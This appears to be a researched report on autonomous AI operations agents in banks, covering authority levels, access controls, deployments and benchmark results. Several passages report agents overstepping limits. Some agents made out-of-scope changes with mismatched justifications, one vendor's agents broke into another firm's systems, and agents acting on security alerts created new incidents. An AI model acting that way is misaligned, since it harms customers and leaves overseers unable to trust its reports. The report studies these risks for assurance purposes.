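# Autonomous AI agents in the operations of banks and other financial institutions: risks and assurance

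## What does an operations agent in a bank do, and what access does it need?

An operations agent is software that helps to run other software systems. In a bank, those systems include the ledgers that hold account balances, the services that send and receive payments, and the apps that customers use. Engineers monitor them around the clock, diagnose failures, and release fixes and improvements. An agent does part of that work using a large language model, a program trained on text to read and write ordinary language and code. The model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing which software tools to use as it goes.

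In January 2026, Ruppert reported in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents were moving from discussion into early practical use among the US brokers that his organisation, FINRA, oversees. The agents he lists include some that write, test and debug code and manage infrastructure. How much such an agent can help, or how much damage it can do, depends heavily on what the firm lets it read and change.

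### The agent loop

Plenty of software uses a language model without being an agent. In *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post from the AI developer Anthropic, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguished "workflows", where a programmer fixes the path through models and tools in advance, from "agents", where the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools.

An agent works in a loop. It starts with a goal, such as finding out why payments are slow. It makes a tool call, which is a single request to another system, like a log search or a restart command. It reads the result and uses it to choose the next call. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, hands the problem to a person, or hits a limit.

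Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, put one turn of this loop into a formula. In simplified notation it reads

$$d \sim \pi(E, C, M, K, T, P), \qquad \text{and } d \in A \text{ whenever } d \text{ is an action}$$

Here $d$ is the agent's next decision, which may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. The decision rule $\pi$ takes in the evidence gathered so far ($E$), the causes still suspected ($C$), a map of which services depend on which ($M$), stored operational knowledge ($K$), the catalogue of tools ($T$) and the agent's permissions ($P$). If the decision is an action, it must come from $A$, the set of actions open to the agent without a new human decision. More evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it doesn't enlarge $A$. The $\sim$ sign means that the decision is drawn from a probability distribution,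 so two runs on the same incident can take different paths.

Unlike an agent, a fixed script runs the same commands in the same order, with whatever branches its writer foresaw, so a reviewer can read it beforehand and know what it will do. A script is usually the better tool for a familiar fault with one known remedy, and Anthropic's own advice is to start with the simplest thing that works. A chat assistant answers a question and leaves the rest to the person who asked. *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’*, a Business Times article on banks in Singapore, says that with generative AI a person normally decides and carries out what follows, while an agentic system plans the steps, selects the tools and starts the actions.

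The boundary is less clear than these contrasts suggest. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it has any two of four properties: an explicit goal, a record of its hypotheses kept throughout the investigation, repeated choice of what to look at or which tool to use, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence. A system with only the first two would qualify without ever choosing a tool. Tool choice matters most to a bank deciding what access to grant, because when an agent chooses its own tools, nobody can list in advance everything it will need to access.

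An agent's stopping rule needs as much care as its goal. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) proposed four budgets for an agent: tool calls, text processed, time elapsed, and the estimated risk that a change breaks a rule. The agent must stop and escalate when any of them runs out. They caution that the loop may never end if the agent can keep producing empty or repeated plans that add to none of the counters.

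### The stages of an incident

Most of an operations agent's work happens during incidents. Zhao and colleagues define an incident as a period in which a service breaches an operational objective or is at credible risk of doing so. An objective might be that nearly all payments get an answer within two seconds. The table covers an incident from the first alarm to the check that it is over.

| Stage | What the stage produces | What an agent reads | What an agent might change |
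|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A judgement that something is abnormal, since when and how badly | Alerts and metrics (regular measurements such as response time) | Usually nothing |
| Triage | Related alerts gathered into one incident, with a severity and an owner | Alerts, open tickets, the list of who owns which service | The ticket |
| Diagnose | An account of the cause, with the evidence for it | Logs, metrics, traces, change records, code, sometimes customer records | Usually nothing, though some tests put load on a live system |
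| Repair | A restart, a rollback, a new setting, or a handover to a person | Written repair procedures, the history of releases | The live service, through the deployment tooling |
| Confirm recovery | Evidence that the service is healthy and the repair broke nothing else | Metrics, queues of waiting work, payment records | The ticket, or the repair itself if it has to be undone |

Deployment tooling means the systems that build, release, configure and roll back software in live use. Zhao and colleagues divide the stages of handling an incident slightly differently. They separate finding the faulty component from explaining the fault, include the recovery check in repair, and add a final stage for learning from the incident. They also warn that a system can do well at one stage and still produce output that is unusable in the next. For example, an agent may classify an incident correctly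 without finding its cause.

Agents suit some stages better than others. For detection, which means scoring a constant stream of measurements, Zhao and colleagues still prefer specialised statistical models to language models, which give mixed gains at high cost. Language models are more useful for interpreting an alert, connecting it to a recent change, and deciding where to look next.

Each source an agent reads at that point has its own weakness. Bilal and colleagues describe logs, each program's running record of its own events, as rich in context but noisy and uneven. Metrics are easy to collect and compare, but quite different failures can produce similar numbers. A trace follows a single request from program to program and comes about as close as telemetry can to showing cause and effect, but firms record only a sample of requests, and the trace can break between services. Unlike the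 other sources, tickets and change records show who approved a change, what it was for, and often the constraints that determine whether undoing it is safe.

Customer data ends up in logs without anyone planning it. When a payment fails, the service may log the account number so that an engineer can find the payment later. An agent with permission to read the logs can then read customer data, even if it never queries a customer database.

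### An illustration: the payment release that leaks memory

The following incident is invented. It adapts an example from Zhao and colleagues to a bank.

A bank releases a new version of its payment service. The new version never discards objects from memory, so its memory use climbs. The program spends more and more time trying to free memory, and payments begin to time out. When the mobile app gets no answer, it sends the request again. These retries add to the load on an already overloaded service, and the delay spreads to connected systems, including the fraud check and the account ledger.

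An agent groups the alerts from the app, the fraud check and the payment service into one incident and assigns it to the payments team. The fraud check is producing the most alerts, but it is not the source of the fault. Retries and queues can make an affected service look worse than the faulty one. The agent therefore checks the memory figures, which began to rise just after the release. It searches the logs of failed payments, and the results contain customer names and account numbers. It then reads the change record and finds the release.

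A restart would free the memory and bring response times down for a while, but it would not fix the leak. Rolling back to the previous version would remove the cause, so the agent proposes the rollback and attaches its evidence. An engineer then has to decide whether to approve it.

Recovery takes longer than the rollback, because payments have to be processed on time again and the queues behind them have to drain. The bank then has to find out what happened to the payments that timed out, which the rollback doesn't resolve. Some may have gone through without the app receiving confirmation, and a retry may have sent some of them twice.

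### Four levels of authority

The same agent, with the same model, could have played a smaller or larger part in that incident, and its authority level describes how large. Zhao and colleagues set the level by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision, and explicitly not by the size of the model, the fluency of its writing or the number of agents working together. The four levels below match the upper four of their five; their lowest level, omitted here, covers tools that only score data handed to them. The last column condenses the minimum safeguards they attach to each level.

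| Authority level | The agent's part in the payment incident | What a person still does | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Summarises the alerts and log extracts it receives and suggests a cause | Chooses the evidence, decides, acts | Sources for each claim, stated uncertainty |
| Investigate | Chooses its own log, metric and change-record searches | Judges the conclusion, makes every change | Restricted read tools, budgets, a record of each call, a stopping rule |
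| Act with approval | Prepares the rollback and carries it out once an engineer agrees | Approves the specific action | Preconditions, a preview, a way to undo the change |
| Act within limits | Rolls the release back by itself because the bank has approved that action in advance | Sets the limits, reviews exceptions | A fixed list of reversible actions, trial on a small share of traffic, checks afterwards, a kill switch |

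An agent at the first level is almost the same as a chat assistant. The loop starts to matter at the second level, where most of the reading also happens. Most published systems are at these two levels. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two could change anything.

Autonomy is more clearly understood as permission that a bank grants, and the bank can grant different amounts of it to the same software. Definitions of "agent" often leave this authority unclear. Ruppert describes agents as completing tasks "autonomously, without human intervention". Taken literally, this would exclude an agent that waits for an engineer's approval, though he goes on to say that oversight varies.

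The largest step in the table is between investigating and acting, because investigating needs only read access and acting needs write access. Bilal and colleagues sort tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. A log search exposes evidence without changing the payment service, and a drafted rollback changes nothing until someone or something runs it. Running it changes what customers can do within seconds. The harms differ in kind as well as in size. A bad write can stop payments, though a second write may restore them. No rollback can undo a bad read that exposes a customer's data. Read access is weaker than write access only in that it cannot change the service, so a bank has to justify each separately.

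Some systems make it awkward to separate read access from write access. A service mesh, the layer that carries traffic between a firm's programs, shows where requests are going and can also redirect them. Zhao and colleagues treat it as both a source of evidence and a control, and they insist on keeping read and write access to it separate. With a single login that covers both, an investigating agent would be able to reroute payments, whatever its instructions.

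### What sets a financial firm apart

Technology companies developed most of these practices for services where an hour of failure means some lost sales or annoyed users. A bank's payment service moves other people's money, and in many payment systems the bank can't reverse a completed transfer on its own. It has to ask the recipient's bank to return the funds, and the recipient may have spent them. The highest authority level relies on reversibility, but a bank can undo a software release more easily than its consequences.

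Supervisors have begun to consider what an agent can do and access when they assess its risk. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig of guidance for US bank examiners, lists factors that include the consequence and reversibility of an action, the scope of a system's permissions and the sensitivity of the data. In one of its examples, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

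Banks also owe their customers confidentiality. Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025), written for US community banks, cites the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, Regulation P and the agencies' guidelines on safeguarding customer information when it discusses agents that assemble anti-money-laundering files. The account numbers in a payment log are the same sort of data, so those duties probably apply to an operations agent too, even though its work is technical. Banks also have a duty of continuity, which means keeping critical services going. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* includes among its considerations how a bank would contain and recover from an AI failure while maintaining critical operations. In the payment incident the two duties conflict, because an agent that can see everything and act at once is better for continuity, but one that sees as little as the task allows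 is better for confidentiality.

Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or system may both make and approve a sensitive change. The engineer who writes a change to the payment service doesn't approve it, which guards against fraud and also against ordinary mistakes, since the second person isn't already convinced that the change is right. An agent that can draft, approve and run a rollback combines those roles. Adding a second agent as approver may not restore the separation. Zhao and colleagues caution against splitting work among agents that share the same context and fail in the same way, and two copies of one model reading the same misleading log fit that description.

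The other habit is the "three lines of defence", which divides responsibility for risk. The first line is the business itself, including the technology teams, which takes risks and has to manage them. The second is the risk function, along with compliance, which sets limits and challenges the first line's judgement. The third is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board. The agent in the payment incident belongs to the first line, and the payments technology team answers for what it does. The risk function should be able to contest that team's decision to let the agent roll back releases unattended. Some months later, an auditor may ask to see every rollback the agent ran, who or what approved each one, and which customers' records the agent read in the process.

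## What do financial institutions use such agents for, and what do they gain?

The case for agents starts with how often bank technology already fails under human management. In early 2025, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee required nine banks and building societies to disclose figures on their outages. These totalled at least 803 hours in two years, according to the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*, excluding a Barclays outage in January 2025 and a Lloyds outage a few weeks later, both on payday for many customers. From the same data, the Cyprus Mail (2025) reported at least 158 incidents, or about five hours each on average. Barclays had the most, with 33, according to Global Relay's *Major UK banks had 803 hours of outages*.

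How much an agent can help with outages depends on what causes them. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, found that the banks most often blamed outside suppliers and planned changes to their own systems, followed by hardware and software faults, human error and too little capacity. An agent can't repair a supplier's service, but it may help engineers realise sooner that the fault lies there. It can help more with planned changes, because the bank controls them and can check them before and after release.

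Banks outside Britain have outages too. The Star's *Singapore regulator says latest DBS digital outage unacceptable* (2023) describes a digital banking outage of about ten hours at DBS, Singapore's biggest bank. It was the bank's second in less than two years.

### Five named deployments

Banks describe their agents in speeches and interviews more often than in technical papers, so we sometimes have to infer an agent's authority level. Coding agents don't fit neatly into the four levels, because they change draft code, which doesn't affect the live service until someone releases it.

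| Firm | What the agent does | Authority level | Who gives the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, Australia | Investigates alarms, suggests a cause and a remedy | Investigate | The bank's head of cloud services, at the supplier's event |
| Macquarie, Australia | Diagnoses incidents, runs written repair procedures, checks releases | Probably acts; approval rules not stated | The bank's head of engineering reliability, at a supplier's conference |
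| BNY, United States | Finds security flaws and writes patches for them | Act with approval | A newspaper report |
| Goldman Sachs, United States | Writes software to a developer's specification | Drafts code for a developer to review | The bank's chief information officer |
| Citi, United States | Carries out coding tasks, simple ones at first | Drafts code; review rules not stated | The bank's chief technology officer |

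Commonwealth Bank's account is the most useful because it shows how long each step of responding to an incident takes. According to iTnews' *CBA's DevOps agent is helping on-call engineers on 2am wake-up duty*, an engineer woken by an alarm needs 20 to 30 minutes to get up, log in and reach the right screen, and nobody investigates the problem until then. If the problem is too complex for the first engineer, a second one goes through the same routine, and the serious investigation can then take one to three hours or longer.

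The bank now sends each alarm to an agent as well as to the engineer. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, built the agent, which checks the affected systems while the engineer is still logging in. It then presents a summary, a likely cause and suggested remedies. Jason Sandery, the bank's head of cloud services, said this could cut the time to find a cause to between 30 and 50 minutes. He added that the agent largely finds the same cause his engineers would, "just a little bit quicker".

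Sandery also described a test in which his team recreated a network fault that had generally taken five to six hours to diagnose and fix. The team expected the agent to fail, but it identified the cause after 25 minutes and proposed roughly the remedy the bank had used. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the human figure includes the repair. The test also covered only one fault, and Sandery described it at an AWS event to a reporter whom AWS had invited. The team did pick a hard problem, which counts in the agent's favour, but a failure would have been much less likely to be presented there. His estimate of 30 to 50 minutes is a better basis for planning.

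Macquarie's figures are larger and harder to interpret. In iTnews' *Macquarie brings agentic SRE to its digital bank* (2026), Phillip Grasso-Nguyen, who leads reliability engineering at the bank, reported 59 percent fewer critical incidents and 99.98 percent availability, which would allow less than two hours of downtime a year. Agents help respond to every incident, and one of them checks each release for failures, which addresses one of the two main causes of the British outages.

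But Macquarie also abolished the boards that approved changes and moved to smaller, more frequent releases, so that each one could do less damage. Either step might have reduced critical incidents even without agents. Grasso-Nguyen was speaking at a conference held by Dynatrace, which supplies the bank's monitoring software and some of its agents, and he did not separate the agents' contribution from that of the other changes.

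Each "digital employee" at BNY is a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). The most important one for technology operations looks for vulnerabilities in the bank's systems, writes code to patch them and asks a human manager for approval. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that BNY's agents do not have broad access to company information.

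BNY's clearest measured gain is in payments. This work differs from running IT systems, but it shows why a bank might prefer an agent to a script. The payments team had tried scripted bots to correct missing country codes and malformed addresses, but the bots needed instructions for every screen, and maintaining them took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs. An agent with only this task now looks up the address, corrects the country code and submits the payment for a person to review. Microsoft, which sells BNY cloud computing and AI tools, reports that checks that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds.

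Other large banks have said less. DBS's *CIO statement* credits AI with faster recovery from incidents but gives no figure and no authority level. JPMorgan Chase has advertised for an engineer to promote "autonomous runbooks" (repair procedures that run without a person), which suggests that the bank wants them but doesn't show that it already uses them.

### Gains in writing software

More figures are available for software development than for any other use, and nearly all of them come from the banks themselves. In 2025 Goldman Sachs began to use Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition. Fortune (2025) reported that the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, hoped Devin would raise productivity by up to three or four times the rate of earlier AI tools. A later profile, American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper*, still describes Devin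 as a pilot and cites efficiency gains of "up to 20%" reported by Argenti. The two figures use different measures, so the reported gains don't show that his hope was wrong. It is also unclear whether the 20% comes from Devin alone, and it is the best case rather than the average.

In *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*, OCBC, another Singapore bank, similarly claims productivity gains of up to 30% from an agentic coding tool.

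Citi's best-known estimate of time saved is for a code-review tool, separate from the Devin agents it is now giving its developers. The bank estimated that 740,000 automated reviews were saving about 100,000 hours a week, according to American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers*. That is two and a half hours per developer, which seems plausible, but it looks high for the number of reviews. Spread evenly over a year, they would come to about 14,000 a week, and each would have to save about seven hours. The saving per review would be lower if use had been heavier recently. However, American Banker's *#37 How Citi's CIO scaled AI to 182,000 workers* later reports 1.5 million reviews and the same 100,000 hours a week, so the hours look more like a standing estimate than a measurement.

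Developers at several banks probably finish some work faster, but the figures don't measure whether the extra code reaches customers or how much time colleagues spend checking it.

### The pressure to patch faster

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to get into a system or disrupt it. Once a flaw becomes known, the bank has to install a patch before somebody exploits it. AI shortens the time available because a model that can read code and explain a bug can do so for an attacker as well as for the bank.

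There are signs that AI agents can help both defenders and attackers. Youngjoon Kim (2026) writes in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* that coding agents can often produce a patch in seconds. To check whether such patches work, he and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested ten combinations of agent software and model on 63 real crashes from a US government competition in automated security. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during testing, according to The Business Times. Nobody had set out to attack that company, which suggests that a deliberate attacker could do a lot with similar tools.

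A bank that refuses to automate accepts more risk each month if it learns of software flaws faster than its engineers can patch them. Suppose it learns of 100 flaws a month, and its engineers can test and release 90 patches. The backlog grows by ten a month. If better tools raise the number of flaws found to 150 a month, the backlog grows by 60 a month, although the engineers are working as well as before.

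Automating the writing of patches solves only part of the problem. Every patch is a planned change, and planned changes are one of the two main causes of outages at British banks. In the example, the limit of 90 comes from testing and release, so an agent that drafts 150 patches in an afternoon moves the queue to the people who test and approve them. BNY's arrangement is limited in this way because a manager must approve each patch. To shorten the queue safely, a bank also has to speed up testing. An agent can help with this in a test environment, without access to the live service.

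This part of the case rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Goldman Sachs, Citi and Commonwealth Bank have published figures on coding and diagnosis, but not on how many days a known flaw stays unfixed.

### What two security teams found

The clearest comparison between reading and acting is in American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026), which covers security operations, where analysts watch for signs of an attack. The article reports a conference talk by Ankit Gupta of Exeter Finance, a car-loan company, and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, a food producer. Both had built AI assistants for their security teams.

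Before the pilots, an analyst who received an alert gathered its context by hand from five to seven tools. The assistant collected the relevant logs and addresses, linked each claim to its evidence, drafted a summary of the case and suggested what the analyst might search for next. Gupta and Mittal reported that the average time to detect a threat fell by 36% and the average time to respond by 22%. The rate of false positives, which are alerts about harmless events, fell by 16 percentage points.

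When the teams asked the model to make decisions or act on alerts, however, it created new incidents. According to Gupta, the gains were in documentation and evidence gathering, "not in the autonomous response". Both teams settled on making the assistant read-only by default and requiring an analyst to approve any action.

These are the presenters' own figures from pilots at a lender and a food company. American Banker reports no comparison group, and it doesn't give the number or severity of the incidents caused by the version that could act on alerts. The talk therefore can't establish that an agent should never act on an alert, but it does show that a team can cut its response time by more than a fifth while the agent makes no changes itself. That is a useful benchmark for anyone proposing to give an agent more authority.

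Gupta and Mittal are also more persuasive in one respect than most of the people quoted above, because they were describing a limit of their own systems, whereas speakers at suppliers' events have good reason to describe a success.

### Adoption is growing faster than profit

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consultancy McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in many industries. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025.

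The profit figure is not directly comparable with the jump in agent use, because it covers every kind of AI and organisations of every size, while the jump occurred only at large organisations. Scaling is also less common in the areas relevant here. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* found that 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering.

Still, the flat line is a reason to treat productivity claims with caution. Eight in ten respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had made them personally more productive, but much of the time saved is not turning into identifiable profit. Running costs offset some of the gain, and about a fifth of respondents said these costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI.

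Profit is also a poor measure of an operations agent's value. When an outage lasts one hour instead of five, most of the benefit goes to customers, who can pay their bills sooner, and the bank's accounts show little gain beyond the compensation it avoids paying. A bank would learn more by comparing the number and length of its outages before and after it deployed the agent.

Financial firms' enthusiasm for AI has also exceeded their results. S&P Global cites a January 2025 survey in which 54% of financial services companies had deployed AI, compared with 46% across all sectors, but the financial firms also abandoned a relatively high share of their projects. In the same report, S&P puts the average efficiency gain for banks at 10% to 25%, which is its own estimate rather than a figure measured by banks.

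### Which gains need write access

Most of the quantified gains don't depend on agents being able to change a live system. Commonwealth Bank's agent saves time by reading while the engineer is still logging in. Gupta and Mittal's assistants read and drafted text. Coding agents need write access to a source code repository, but a separate step with its own checks deploys the code. BNY's payment agent prepares corrections for a person to review.

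Macquarie is the main exception. Its agent that runs repair procedures will sometimes have to restart or reconfigure something, and part of the bank's improvement may come from that. Its release checker is a less clear exception, because it needs only the power to hold back a release, not to alter the payment service. The worst it can do by mistake is delay a change, but if that change is an urgent security patch, the delay leaves the vulnerability open for longer.

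Commonwealth Bank's timings suggest that letting an agent make repairs unattended at night might add little. The engineer reaches the screen 20 to 30 minutes after the alarm, and the agent is likely to take 30 to 50 minutes to find the cause, so the engineer is usually there in time to judge its recommendation. Letting the agent act alone would save only the minutes the engineer spends judging, and would remove the person who might notice a wrong diagnosis.

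Write access would save more time where diagnosis is almost instant, as with a familiar fault. But Simon Davies, the bank's head of core banking technology, told the same event that its systems could already handle a class of known issues without human intervention before the agent was introduced. Write access would therefore mainly help with faults that are too unfamiliar for existing automation and too numerous for the engineers on duty. A growing backlog of patches may be the most likely place to find them.

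## How well do agents diagnose and repair faults in live systems?

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a live system where new faults kept arriving before the old ones had gone, the setting in which write access should help most. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The best of the ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

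### About sixty faults in an hour

The researchers ran three demonstration applications, two web shops and a train-ticket service, under constant traffic from simulated customers. Each application consists of 11 to 41 small programs, called services, that depend on one another. A scheduler introduced about sixty faults over an hour, at a rate that rose fourfold over the run. Each fault stayed active for four to twelve minutes before the scheduler removed it, so on average about six were active at once. The scheduler then introduced no new faults for half an hour.

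The mix of faults is based on a study of severe incidents at a large cloud service, where faulty code was the most common cause, at 27%. Some faults were crude, such as cutting a network connection. Others were plausible code changes that passed automated tests and went out through the normal release process, as many of a bank's own faults do.

Nobody told the agent that anything was wrong. It ran every two minutes for up to 110 seconds, with the full list of alerts so far and its own notes from earlier rounds. It had ten tools for reading, one for reporting and eight for making changes, such as restarts, rollbacks and code patches. Every change had to pass a runtime check, which is a test made outside the agent before the change goes ahead.

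Nine of the ten methods used a language model. They included two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and several agents designed for operations. The tenth, Runbook, is a fixed table that links each kind of alert to one action, such as a rollback when errors rise.

Tian and colleagues ran each of the nine with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and they acknowledge that neither is the most capable available. The strongest models are probably much more capable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of a model's ability. The later GPT-6 Luna scores 29.9, while GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, scores 52.4. A stronger model might therefore do considerably better than the two behind the results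 below.

### How the score works

For a run with $n$ faults, the score is

$$\text{Score} = 100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i+a_ib_i+a_ib_ic_i}{3}$$

Each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For fault $i$, $a_i$ records whether the agent grouped the fault's alerts into a separate incident, $b_i$ whether it named exactly the right service and the faulty item in it, and $c_i$ whether its repair worked while the fault was still active. Because the terms multiply, an agent that fixes a fault without finding the cause gets no credit for the repair. The last letter, $d$, records whether the agent attempted a forbidden operation at any point in the run.

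Suppose a run has four faults. The agent repairs one, locates the cause of another, only groups the alerts for a third, and misses the fourth. It earns 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for these, which average 1/2, so the score is 50. If the agent also tries once to read a protected secret, such as a password, $d$ becomes 1 and the score falls to 25.

An agent can therefore score 67 without repairing anything. A second forbidden attempt lowers the score no more than the first, and changes to the wrong service don't lower it. Tian and colleagues report those changes separately, as the share of an agent's actions that fell outside the services affected by the incident it said it was fixing. A bank would probably care more about that share than about the headline score.

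### Agents sort alerts well and repair almost nothing

The table shows nine of the 19 combinations of method and model.

| Method and model | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired | Actions out of scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 31.3 |
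| ORBIT, GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | Took no action | 25.9 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 21.7% | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 1.5% | 23.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 10.4% | 20.4 |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.9% | 12.5% | 0% | 34.9% | 16.3 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent came first, and much of its lead came from ordinary software. It groups alerts with written rules, then calls the model once per round to suggest causes and repairs. RAG uses the same prompt and data but has the model group the alerts too. The rules added about 18 points with Kimi K2.5 and 23 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Runbook, which uses no model, came second overall.

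Only Keep-agent carried any fault through all three stages, and it did so three times, once among 57 faults and twice among 59. The other agents that acted usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a service that needed a rollback after a bad release. It first tried two settings changes and a patch that the runtime check rejected, and by the time it got to the rollback, the scheduler was about to remove the fault. In another run with the same kind of fault, Keep-agent rolled the service back within about three minutes.

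The time limit makes these repair rates look worse than they are. Every fault in this test would have ended before an on-call engineer at Commonwealth Bank reached the right screen. Tian and colleagues tested no human engineers, so their results can't show that agents are worse than people at this work. They also tested ReAct, a simple loop that alternates reasoning and tool calls, in some easier runs with only five faults, each left active until the end. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct repaired 50% of these faults, compared with 0.6% in the full test. The easier runs differed in several other ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer faults from that of more time. ReAct completed all three stages for only 17% of the faults, so it made most of its repairs without a correct grouping and diagnosis.

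The most worrying result for a bank is that between a fifth and a third of ReAct's changes were out of scope, meaning they fell outside the incident it gave as the reason. Most of the changes it made with Kimi K2.5 were to services that were broken at the time, so it seems often to have responded to a real fault but cited the wrong incident. An engineer asked to approve such a change would see a justification that didn't match it.

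No agent attempted any of the three forbidden operations, which were reading a secret, deleting the application's whole environment and editing the test's rules. This is only somewhat reassuring, because none of these operations was among the 19 tools on offer, and an agent would have had to ask for something that wasn't on its list.

Tian and colleagues also measured failed and slow customer requests against a run with no agent. RAG with Kimi K2.5 did 50% worse than no agent, but this measure is noisy. ORBIT made no changes, yet it did 7% better than no agent with one model and 1% better with the other. A method called OpsMem made only five changes in three runs and did 24% worse. Chance could also explain a good part of RAG's result.

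### Why another test gives much higher figures

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on similar technology. Depending on the pairing of agent and model, diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% and repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%.

In each of SREGym's 90 problems, an agent investigates a live test system, submits a written diagnosis, and then tries to repair the fault. A language model marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and the agent passes with a score of at least seven ninths. This marking agreed with a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. For repairs, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

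In one of the difficult problems, a hotel-booking service gives up on each connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief overload then sets off a flood of retries, as in the payment incident, and the retries keep the service down after the overload has passed. Success rates differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure, and agents did best on faults in the applications themselves. When two faults occurred together, agents tended to explain only part of the problem.

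The two headline figures, 41.3 and 78.5, measure different things. The closest comparison is between repair rates, which were 78.5% in SREGym and 2.4% in SRE-Marathon, and several design differences contribute to the gap. A SREGym agent knows that there is an incident, has only that incident to deal with, and finishes when it submits its answer. It can describe the cause in its own words, whereas SRE-Marathon gives no credit for a correct cause under a different name. Both tests used Kimi K2.5, but Clark and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The number of simultaneous faults and the time allowed probably account for most of the gap, judging by ReAct's improvement in the easier runs.

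SREGym is closer to a single alarm, while SRE-Marathon is closer to a day when one bad release causes failures in several systems. A bank would have most use for an agent that could act on that kind of day.

### Simple set-ups diagnose better than specialised agents

A bank that wants an agent to diagnose faults could build one around its own procedures or give a general model the data and let it investigate. Bi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 90 recorded incidents from eight public collections. For each incident, a method received the abnormal period, a list of components, and the recorded logs, metrics and other data. It had to name the component at fault and couldn't change anything.

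They tried three simple set-ups. The first sends a package of evidence to the model in a single call, the second lets the model write database queries, and the third is Codex, which writes and runs its own analysis code. These set-ups ranked the right component first in 65%, 73% and 77% of cases respectively, averaged over the mid-priced models on which each ran. Five published agents with hand-built procedures did so in 16% to 53% of cases, and statistical methods without a language model in 6% to 39%. Picking a component at random would succeed 5.5% of the time.

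One incident shows how a fixed procedure can fail. A shop's inventory service stopped accepting connections. It logged no errors because requests no longer reached it, but the shopping cart's log filled with refused connections (609 lines, against 43 beforehand). All three simple set-ups found those lines and correctly identified the inventory service as the source of the fault. Flow-of-Action, a hand-built agent, followed a procedure with no step for reading logs and wrongly identified the cart.

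The comparison somewhat disadvantages Flow-of-Action, which normally receives the fault type with the alert and uses it to choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed the answer. They also note that they haven't shown that fixed procedures cause the lower accuracy. Showing this would require removing the fixed steps from one of these agents and testing it again.

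Codex did poorly in SRE-Marathon, where a rule-based method did best, but the test conditions were different. Tian and colleagues had disabled Codex's ability to run its own code and gave it under two minutes per round, whereas Bi and colleagues let it write code for up to an hour on one incident that had already been identified. Both results are consistent with using fixed rules to group large numbers of alerts into incidents, then having a model investigate each incident freely.

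Stronger models were also more consistent. In three attempts at the same 90 cases, Codex with the cheap GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, it scored between 86.7% and 87.8%. A bank that tests a cheap model only once could easily misjudge it. Better models can also be fast and cheap. Sol with database queries reached 85.6%, taking 45 seconds and costing about eight cents per case.

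An agent that investigates freely needs wide read access, which is awkward for a bank. In the single-call set-up, a program chooses what the model sees and could in principle remove customer data first. With GPT-6 Astra, this set-up solved 74 of the 90 cases, compared with 78 for Codex with free access to the files. Those figures come from one attempt each, but if the gap really is that small, a bank with a strong model would lose little accuracy by restricting what the model reads.

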